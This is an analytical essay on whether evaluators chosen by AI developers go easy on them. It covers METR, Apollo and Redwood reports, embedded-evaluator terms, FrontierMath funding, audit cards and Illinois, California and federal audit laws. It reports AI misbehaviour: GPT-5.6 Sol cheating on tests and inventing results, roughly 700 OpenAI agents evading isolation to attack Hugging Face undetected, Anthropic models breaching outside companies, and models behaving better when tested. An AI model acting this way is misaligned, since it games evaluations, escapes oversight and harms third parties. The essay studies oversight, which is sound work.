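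METR kept more of its evidence in an earlier project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But Shlegeris says the report was deliberately made hard to use for comparing companies. He thinks comparisons put pressure on developers to behave better, but also make them less willing to share private information. A principal who wants to know about the industry may prefer a report without comparisons, but such a report is less useful for deciding which developer to trust.

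Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own opinions on the difficult scientific questions. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and tough, so developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The signalling argument for strict monitors depends on outsiders being able to tell strict monitors from lenient ones.

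### Working for free

An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose its access to developers. All 19 of METR's partnerships needed a developer's cooperation, which the developer can refuse next time. If donors support an evaluator partly because it has that access, losing it could eventually cost the evaluator money too. Scientific reviewers whom authors suggest are more generous than those whom editors pick, even though authors don't pay them, so an evaluator that charges no fee may still be lenient.

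DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients help keep it honest. This protection is weaker for evaluators of AI developers, because there are only a handful of leading developers, and one that sees an evaluator embarrass a rival may decide not to invite that evaluator. The pressure for honesty has to come from donors, other researchers and the public, who can discover that an evaluator was too lenient only if something goes wrong or another evaluator looks at the same evidence.

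Some organisations can risk offending a developer. Shlegeris wrote that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with AI companies, so being shut out would be a "bummer" but wouldn't threaten its existence.

Limited access can ruin an assessment even if the evaluator is not afraid to report what it finds. Suppose 50 employees worked on a model and 5 of them know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviews 10 at random has a 69% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the developer picks the 10, it can reduce that chance to zero. The evaluator may then report everything it heard and still find nothing wrong with the model.

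An evaluator could respond by giving bad marks to developers that refuse access. Suppose developers' true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a developer that refuses access gets a 50, every developer below 50 will refuse. Their true average is 25, so the evaluator lowers the mark for refusal to 25, and those between 25 and 50 now do better by granting access. If the evaluator keeps doing this, only the very worst have any reason to refuse.

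In practice, a developer may also refuse because it has secrets to protect, and then the bad mark is wrong. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers, gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed so little. Some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then found the site less credible. A developer can use such a mistake to discredit an evaluator among its own staff, who know more about its safety work than outsiders do.

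The public also may not notice when a developer turns an evaluator away. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model METR is working on, or when. This helps METR keep secrets, which is one reason developers give it access. But it also means outsiders can't easily tell an evaluation that never took place from one that nobody has announced yet.

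### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators.

The promises did not specify who would choose the evaluators or what they could publish. Both companies kept the right to choose. Reuters reported in October that they also sought a lot of control over publication because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more flexible.

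Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing what was redacted.

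OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The terms vary a great deal between evaluators:

| Evaluator | Access | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
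| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risks, incidents and practices | No veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the models and staff | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
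| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site; models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Will share its conclusions with the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access", which the announcement doesn't define | Models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. METR is in the top tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after it finishes its current review. SecureBio's position resembles that of a first-term auditor in an Italian town who hoped the mayor would reappoint him. Anthropic may sensibly want to see whether SecureBio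 can keep information confidential before sharing more, but SecureBio also has a reason to avoid annoying the company that will decide.

Apollo's terms are a compromise between OpenAI's secrecy and readers' need to check the results. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo meets, although Apollo can suggest some. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that, in return, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

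Another condition restricts what Apollo can publish from its conversations with OpenAI's employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company hold back a true account that isn't documented. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. That may make OpenAI reluctant to decline, unless it declines so often that readers stop paying attention.

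METR's access at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. Its first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine successive versions of the model and the records of its misbehaviour. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

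Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI approves team members and decides whom they talk to. Mowshowitz is happier with the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI hasn't given them the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI's own description supports this. The company says evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", a passage that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes.

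Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like contract work, and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire apparently refused, which suggests it values its independence. Even so, a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

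These arrangements still give evaluators much more than they had a few months earlier. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the three outside investigators, from METR and Redwood, two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. One person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Four months is long enough for an evaluator to find a gap in the evidence, ask for more and notice if nobody provides it.

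### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Evaluators can also have ties to a developer that readers don't know about. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch didn't disclose this until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

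Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role either. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch explained in January 2025 that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

None of this shows that o3's score was wrong, and Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. But a developer can benefit from having the answers without training on them. It could test several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best, like the hotel that published only its highest fire-safety score.

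Epoch promised to be clearer from the start about funding and data access in future, and it now discloses how much of FrontierMath OpenAI can see. It also withholds the solutions to some problems from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen, it may have benefited from that access. This check is fairly weak, because with 250 shared solutions and 50 withheld ones for problems of the same difficulty, a model that solves about half the problems could show a gap of up to 15 percentage points by chance.

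### What an audit card would disclose

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation come with a standard account of how the evaluators worked. An audit card would cover six things:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they examined and why
- the methods they used
- the access, time, money and computing power they had
- the integrity of the process, including how someone chose the evaluators and who paid them
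- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Evaluators would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card could leave out confidential details.

Staufer and colleagues then graded 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, scoring each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 1.25 for explaining what was examined, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports included any information on integrity, and all were developers' own papers, two from Google and one from Cohere. The seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK's AISI all scored 0 on integrity.

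These grades measure what the reports disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean an evaluator lacked integrity. METR could have raised its score just by writing that it took no payment. Some grades are also out of date, since METR's 2026 reports on Anthropic begin by explaining the company's right to redact them.

With a card, FrontierMath's readers would have known about OpenAI's funding from the beginning, or at least seen a suspicious blank. The account of how a developer chose its evaluator would be more useful if it also named the evaluators the developer had considered and turned down, because approaching five evaluators and picking the most accommodating is quite different from approaching one and accepting its terms.

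## Have evaluators picked by AI developers gone easy on them?

Outsiders rarely learn which evaluators a developer turned down, so they have to judge the ones it chose mainly by their published reports. METR's reports from 2025 and 2026 are useful for this because they describe the terms METR worked under, including some that cast doubt on its independence.

### A model that cheated on its tests

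Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, it let METR test it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task the model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

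| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR said none of these figures was a robust measurement. The finding brought OpenAI bad publicity, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, but didn't stop the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days after METR's report, also admitted that the model had cheated and invented research results, as R&D World noted. Since OpenAI was prepared to admit this too, reporting it was an easier test of METR's candour than reporting something OpenAI wanted to hide would have been.

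METR's overall judgement was more favourable. It didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR had no reliable measurement of its own, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI went further and said Sol hadn't reached even the lower "High" threshold.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported its model's misbehaviour, because a company that catches this might also catch something worse. It warned that a better-behaved model could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide what it does wrong. The argument is reasonable, but it makes evidence against the model count in OpenAI's favour. An evaluator who wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI would find it easy to accept, much as auditors can sincerely accept a client's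 argument about an overdue debt.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says the teams were supposed to check only for secrets, and that their review didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR told readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust oversight.

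### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 acting against people's interests on its own initiative. METR graded Anthropic's reasoning on 15 claims and found significant problems with the reasoning on eight, but it agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the claims themselves. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

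METR's main objections were that Opus 4.6 may have recognised some tests as tests and behaved better because of it, and that Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees for evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

Anthropic also told METR privately about methodological problems in one of Anthropic's experiments, which measured how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The problems had probably made the model look better at this than it was. METR published this anyway, and added that it now thought Anthropic's other experiments were slightly more likely to contain errors.

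Private information could help Anthropic too. METR downgraded an objection about the incentives in Anthropic's training after seeing further, unpublished results. Anthropic also removed five passages from the public version of its own report. METR thought the removals were reasonable overall. But it said that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that another passage labelled as intellectual property didn't contain any.

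In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a different report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR said the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since the model's release.

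Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR also reviewed the expected changes. METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first, so Anthropic couldn't erase the criticism by correcting the mistakes. In the second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still says that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

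METR (2025) had also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in an October 2025 review of an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three of these reviews. The simplest explanation is that the risks were very low. But an evaluator that wanted to protect both its reputation and its access might also criticise a developer's reasoning while accepting its conclusion.

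The absence of a catastrophe since then hardly helps tell these explanations apart. A model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which most people would consider alarming, would still have a 98% chance of not causing one.

### Findings without names

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in early 2026 the agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

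This reflected badly on the industry, but less so on any particular company. Companies could redact private information about themselves or have METR publish it without their names. METR gave them no right to approve the whole report, though it says companies had some interesting supporting details removed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

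Anonymity weakens the penalty for carelessness. Suppose one of the four companies monitors its agents badly and would lose 100 units of trust if this were known. If METR says only that one of the four is careless, readers may spread the blame evenly. The careless company then loses only 25 units, and so does each of the three careful ones. In the deterrence condition, the penalty has fallen by three-quarters, while detection and candour are unchanged.

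A company could also leave the project at any time before it approved the release of its private information, and METR would not tell anyone. A company could therefore have withdrawn after reading an unflattering private report about itself. METR says it offered this option partly to maintain good relationships with companies.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Platformer described how the report revived alarm about the attack, which OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier. Senator Josh Hawley later sent OpenAI 16 questions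 about it and said a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The report was damaging even though OpenAI had limited what it could cover. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. None covered the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI itself added one of the seven, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. That was fair to ask, because many of the agents had been trying to solve impossible tasks, but the answer could also shift some blame onto the test.

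OpenAI itself disclosed some of the worst news. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's own report revealed that its monitoring had failed and that it did not learn of the breach for a week. The outside investigators were not allowed to assess that monitoring. But OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, which were the subject of another of the seven questions.

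The investigators got more evidence by being open about what was missing. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from such incomplete data. On their second visit, they took a random sample of messages and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, raising coverage to over 90%.

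This suggests that an evaluator can gain some influence from the right to describe the limits of its work, provided the developer cares how the report will look. It also shows how misleading a well-intentioned report could have been if the investigators had stopped after two days and hadn't mentioned the gaps.

Their access still fell short of what METR wanted. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and search its training data. These investigators couldn't run the main model, and its training was outside their remit. They also had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident, to analyse most of it. They acknowledge that they would have struggled to notice if Sol had misled them.

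OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI sent comments four times. In response, the investigators corrected errors and changed some of the report's emphasis and tone, but they say they stand by their claims and conclusions. METR had said in June that OpenAI's review of the Sol report didn't affect that report's tone.

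### An outside contractor's mistake

Later in July, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) explain in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another. Nobody noticed until Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield, who want licensed bodies to verify developers' safety, argue that the public would never have known if Anthropic had kept quiet.

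The contractor's mistake looks like incompetence rather than bias, because a biased evaluator would tend to make mistakes that help its client, and this mistake embarrassed Anthropic. The contractor didn't notice the breaches, so the episode is weak evidence of whether it would have reported a breach it knew about.

A long list of evaluators' mistakes might show whether they have gone easy on developers, but a single mistake can't. Evaluators who are merely careless should make errors that favour developers about as often as errors that hurt them. If so, at least nine out of ten errors would favour developers only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). The list would have to come from independent checks, because a developer has more reason to look for errors that make it look bad than for errors that make it look good.

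### Does criticism cost an evaluator its access?

METR's critical reports didn't end its relationship with either company. OpenAI brought METR in after the Hugging Face incident, a month after METR's embarrassing report on Sol. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Anthropic gave METR early access to Claude Opus 5.5 and let it review two sections of its August risk report. Both companies later chose METR as an embedded evaluator.

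METR may be unusually hard to drop, however, because it has plenty of money from donors and is so well known that journalists would probably notice if a developer stopped working with it. A small evaluator could lose its access without anyone hearing about it. A developer can also punish an evaluator by offering it less time or fewer documents and saying that its own staff are busy.

The evaluators' own statements are better evidence of pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. METR also says in the Frontier Risk Report that it challenged only the more serious redactions because it wanted to keep good relationships. These statements are believable because evaluators gain little by admitting such things.

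An evaluator that could survive losing its access, as Shlegeris says Redwood could, might still feel this pressure. It may fear that a harsh report will make other companies refuse access, and that the public will then learn less. An evaluator picked by lottery would have the same worry as long as developers could refuse to take part. Some of the leniency in these reports may therefore come from evaluation being voluntary, and would remain if somebody else picked the evaluator.

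Neither METR nor government evaluators such as the UK's AISI take fees from developers, so a difference between their reports would be weak evidence about the effect of fees, especially if they had tested different models. AISI, like METR, has published unflattering findings, including a report cited by Wijk and colleagues on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber tests.

### What the published reports can't show

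Evaluators picked by AI developers have published findings that they would have withheld if they cared only about pleasing developers. METR reported that OpenAI's flagship model was the worst cheater it had tested and that Anthropic hadn't justified its claim about automated research. METR and Redwood also described hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company.

Developers decide which evaluations take place. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Outsiders can't tell how many damaging evaluations a developer stopped.

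Even with a complete set of reports, we couldn't tell how letting developers choose their evaluators affects the findings, because we wouldn't know what a different evaluator would have written about the same model. Lennox faced this problem when he studied companies that changed auditors, but he could estimate the missing opinions from thousands of similar companies. There are only a few leading AI developers, and METR wrote or helped write most of the reports discussed here. If METR is unusually candid, its record could make chosen evaluators as a group look better than they are.

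When METR says that the risk from a model is very low, nobody has an independent measurement to check that against. In Gujarat, by contrast, back-checkers could measure the same chimney again and find that the auditor's figure was wrong.

### How to test the effect of choice

An experiment could solve most of these problems by having two evaluators assess the same model, as when Schroter and colleagues compared reviewers of the same scientific paper. The developer would pick one evaluator from an approved list, and a lottery would pick the other. Both would get the same version of the model, the same documents and staff, and the same amount of time. Neither would see the other's work.

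A neutral body would also secretly plant some problems. It could insert errors in the developer's safety evidence, such as a miscounted survey, or train a hidden bad behaviour into a copy of the model. Each evaluator would give this body its raw notes before the developer saw a draft of the report. The body would measure detection as the share of planted problems that appeared in the notes, and candour as the share of those that the evaluator then included in its report.

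Suppose there are 20 planted problems. The evaluator picked by the developer finds 12 and reports 9, so its detection is 60% and its candour is 75%. An evaluator picked by lottery finds 10 and reports all of them, so its detection is 50% and its candour is 100%. The developer's pick finds two more problems, but the public learns about one more from the evaluator picked by lottery.

The neutral body would have to keep both the published report and the draft from before the developer's redactions. Otherwise it might blame the evaluator for omitting something the developer removed. METR and Redwood's private report on the Hugging Face incident, with its 100 excerpts, is the kind of document this comparison would need.

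A second lottery could separate the effect of being picked from the effect of hoping to be picked again. The neutral body would tell half of the chosen evaluators that the developer will choose next time, and tell the other half that a lottery will decide. If the first half were less candid, the likely reason would be the hope of more work.

The experiment would need to be large. If chosen evaluators reported 50% of planted problems and assigned ones reported 70%, researchers would need about 90 planted problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 10 problems per assessment, that means nine assessments per group. But an evaluator who catches one problem is more likely to catch others. If the correlation between problems in the same assessment were 0.2, each group would need about 25 assessments, or 50 in total, more than twice the 22 on METR's list. Using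 written safety reports instead of models would make the experiment cheaper, but it would test only how evaluators review evidence.

Evaluators would also know they were in an experiment, even if they didn't know which problems were fake. This might make them more careful than usual, as back-checks seem to have done for Gujarat's auditors, so the experiment could underestimate how lenient they normally are.

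It would also miss the pressure that Wijk and colleagues describe. If both evaluators soften their reports so that developers keep inviting outsiders, the two reports will look equally candid. To measure that pressure, researchers would need to compare evaluations that developers can refuse with evaluations that they can't.

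## Which rules would change who picks the auditors of AI developers?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an outside audit, but the developers will still choose the auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would go further than any of the state laws, but all of them leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

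### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of developers that train very large models and have revenues above $500 million. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

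This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still hope for another contract. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million on each annual audit and expects to keep the client for ten more years. At a discount rate of 10%, that future work is worth about $6 million today. The act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a harsh auditor the following year, so the auditor can lose money by being candid.

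The act doesn't define "financial interest" either. A court might have to decide whether the term covers a consultancy like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. But the developer writes the plan, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous. Even if the auditor were drawn by lot, a developer that promises very little could pass an honest audit, much as a carbon project can pass by following a registry's generous rules.

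State officials may also see less than the auditor. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes the audit report with its own redactions, and officials are entitled only to that version. The developer has to justify its redactions, but officials would struggle to check the justification without seeing the missing text.

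Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. As Levi and colleagues explain, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer that must have an audit. A thorough audit might cost more than $1 million, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

### California's two laws

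California regulates AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Under the law described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must join a public register from 2029. The state can remove auditors for misconduct after giving them a chance to correct it. But auditors don't have to pass a test to join. They describe their own services, qualifications and methods, and the state says that registration isn't an endorsement.

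The law bars people from auditing their own work, or from auditing a developer within 12 months of holding a relevant job there. It is less strict about auditors going to work for a developer they have audited. An earlier version made them wait 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bans them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

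The other law, SB 813, concerns *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI developers' safety. The official text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), records the governor's approval on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, announced the signing in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists it as law. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed.

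The confusion may come from the bill's many changes. The Institute describes a version that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an approved body's standards. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, summarises a January 2026 version that would have set up a state commission on AI standards. The final law contains neither provision. It gives an existing state agency until 2028 to decide how it will approve IVOs and when it will suspend them.

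Using an IVO is voluntary, and the developer can pay it at market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system.

This is probably better than full protection from lawsuits. If any approved certificate could defeat a lawsuit, a developer would have a strong reason to choose the most lenient IVO. Under the final law, opposing lawyers can argue that an audit was superficial, so a certificate from a strict IVO may help a developer more in court than one from a lenient IVO.

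Connecticut has a similar pilot scheme. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certificates help developers in court but don't fully protect them, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require yearly audits much like those in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026 and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

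An IVO would have a broader job than an auditor in Illinois. It would judge whether the developer's safety plan was good enough and whether the developer followed it. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials could demand the unredacted version. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

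But the standard leaves a lot of room for judgement. The FRONTIER Act treats a model as safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO that wanted to keep its client could sincerely adopt an optimistic estimate of the benefits.

| Rule | Status | Is an audit compulsory? | Who picks and pays? | Who approves auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
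| Illinois act | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, for large developers | Developer | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register starts by 2029 | No | Developer | State keeps a register |
| California SB 813 | Law; approval rules due by 2028 | No | Developer | State agency |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | Certificate helps in court | Usually the developer | State department |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Yes, with an IVO for the largest developers | Developer | Commerce Department, for IVOs |

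The Illinois act, the California laws and the federal bill don't restrict a developer's power to dismiss its auditor or hire a different one next time. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't remove that power either.

The European Union comes closer to assigning monitors. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to find outside evaluators for their riskiest models. There are some exceptions, including for developers that search but can't find a qualified evaluator. But the EU's AI Act, which is binding, allows the European Commission itself to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

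### The case for a licensed list

Some supporters of IVOs want developers to choose. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed *regulatory markets*, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must pay one of them for oversight. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation. The Institute for Law & AI summarises the argument this way: governments understand AI less well than developers do, and fixed rules quickly go out of date, whereas private verifiers work more closely with the technology and competition should push them to improve their methods.

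Developers may also know which IVO understands their technology best. Suppose there are four IVOs, and for each developer one of them is a specialist that finds 80% of serious problems, while the others find 50%. A lottery would assign a developer its specialist a quarter of the time, so the assigned IVO would find 57.5% on average. If assigned IVOs report everything they find, a specialist chosen by the developer would still report more serious problems on average, as long as it reports at least 72% of those it finds (57.5 / 80).

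But developers may compare IVOs on leniency as well as skill. Suppose four licensed IVOs would find and report 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of serious problems in any developer's systems. If a lottery assigned IVOs to developers, they would report 75% of serious problems on average. If every developer picked the most lenient IVO, that would fall to 60%. The government could raise it to 70% by withdrawing that IVO's licence, so when developers choose this way, the result depends on the worst IVO that keeps its licence.

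The threat of losing a licence can also make IVOs more candid. An IVO that loses its licence loses all its clients, including any that wouldn't mind its leniency. If it has three clients worth 100 each, and reporting a problem would lose it one of them, staying silent is no longer more profitable once the chance of being exposed and losing its licence reaches a third.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give an IVO a strong reason to report problems. But it might also report every weakness it could imagine to protect itself, making the serious ones harder for officials to spot.

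The government can punish an IVO for staying quiet only if someone discovers its silence. If only a catastrophe would expose an unreported problem, and the chance of one is 2%, the IVO in the example would expect to lose only 6 by staying quiet. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only two or three IVOs, because developers would have few others to choose from.

### Insurance instead of auditors

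The Institute for Law & AI objects that IVOs would have a financial interest in pleasing the developers that pick and pay them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Unlike an auditor, which can keep its fee after missing a danger, an insurer may have to pay for the damage. The insurer would therefore want an inspector who finds problems, and could hire one itself.

However, insurers also compete for clients. Suppose five honest insurers estimate a developer's yearly accident losses. The true figure is $10 million, and their errors have a standard deviation of $3 million. If each charges what it expects to pay, the cheapest policy will cost about $6.5 million on average. The developer will tend to pick the insurer that most underestimates the danger, like the hotel that published its best fire-safety score.

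Insurers have more reason than fire inspectors to correct this, because they lose money if they keep charging too little. They can learn about common accidents from experience, but very little about rare ones. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has a 99% chance of going a decade without paying for one.

Insurance policies also limit what the insurer pays. Suppose this catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage and the policy covers up to $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million of it. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000. The insurer has no reason to cut the premium by enough to make the developer adopt the safeguard.

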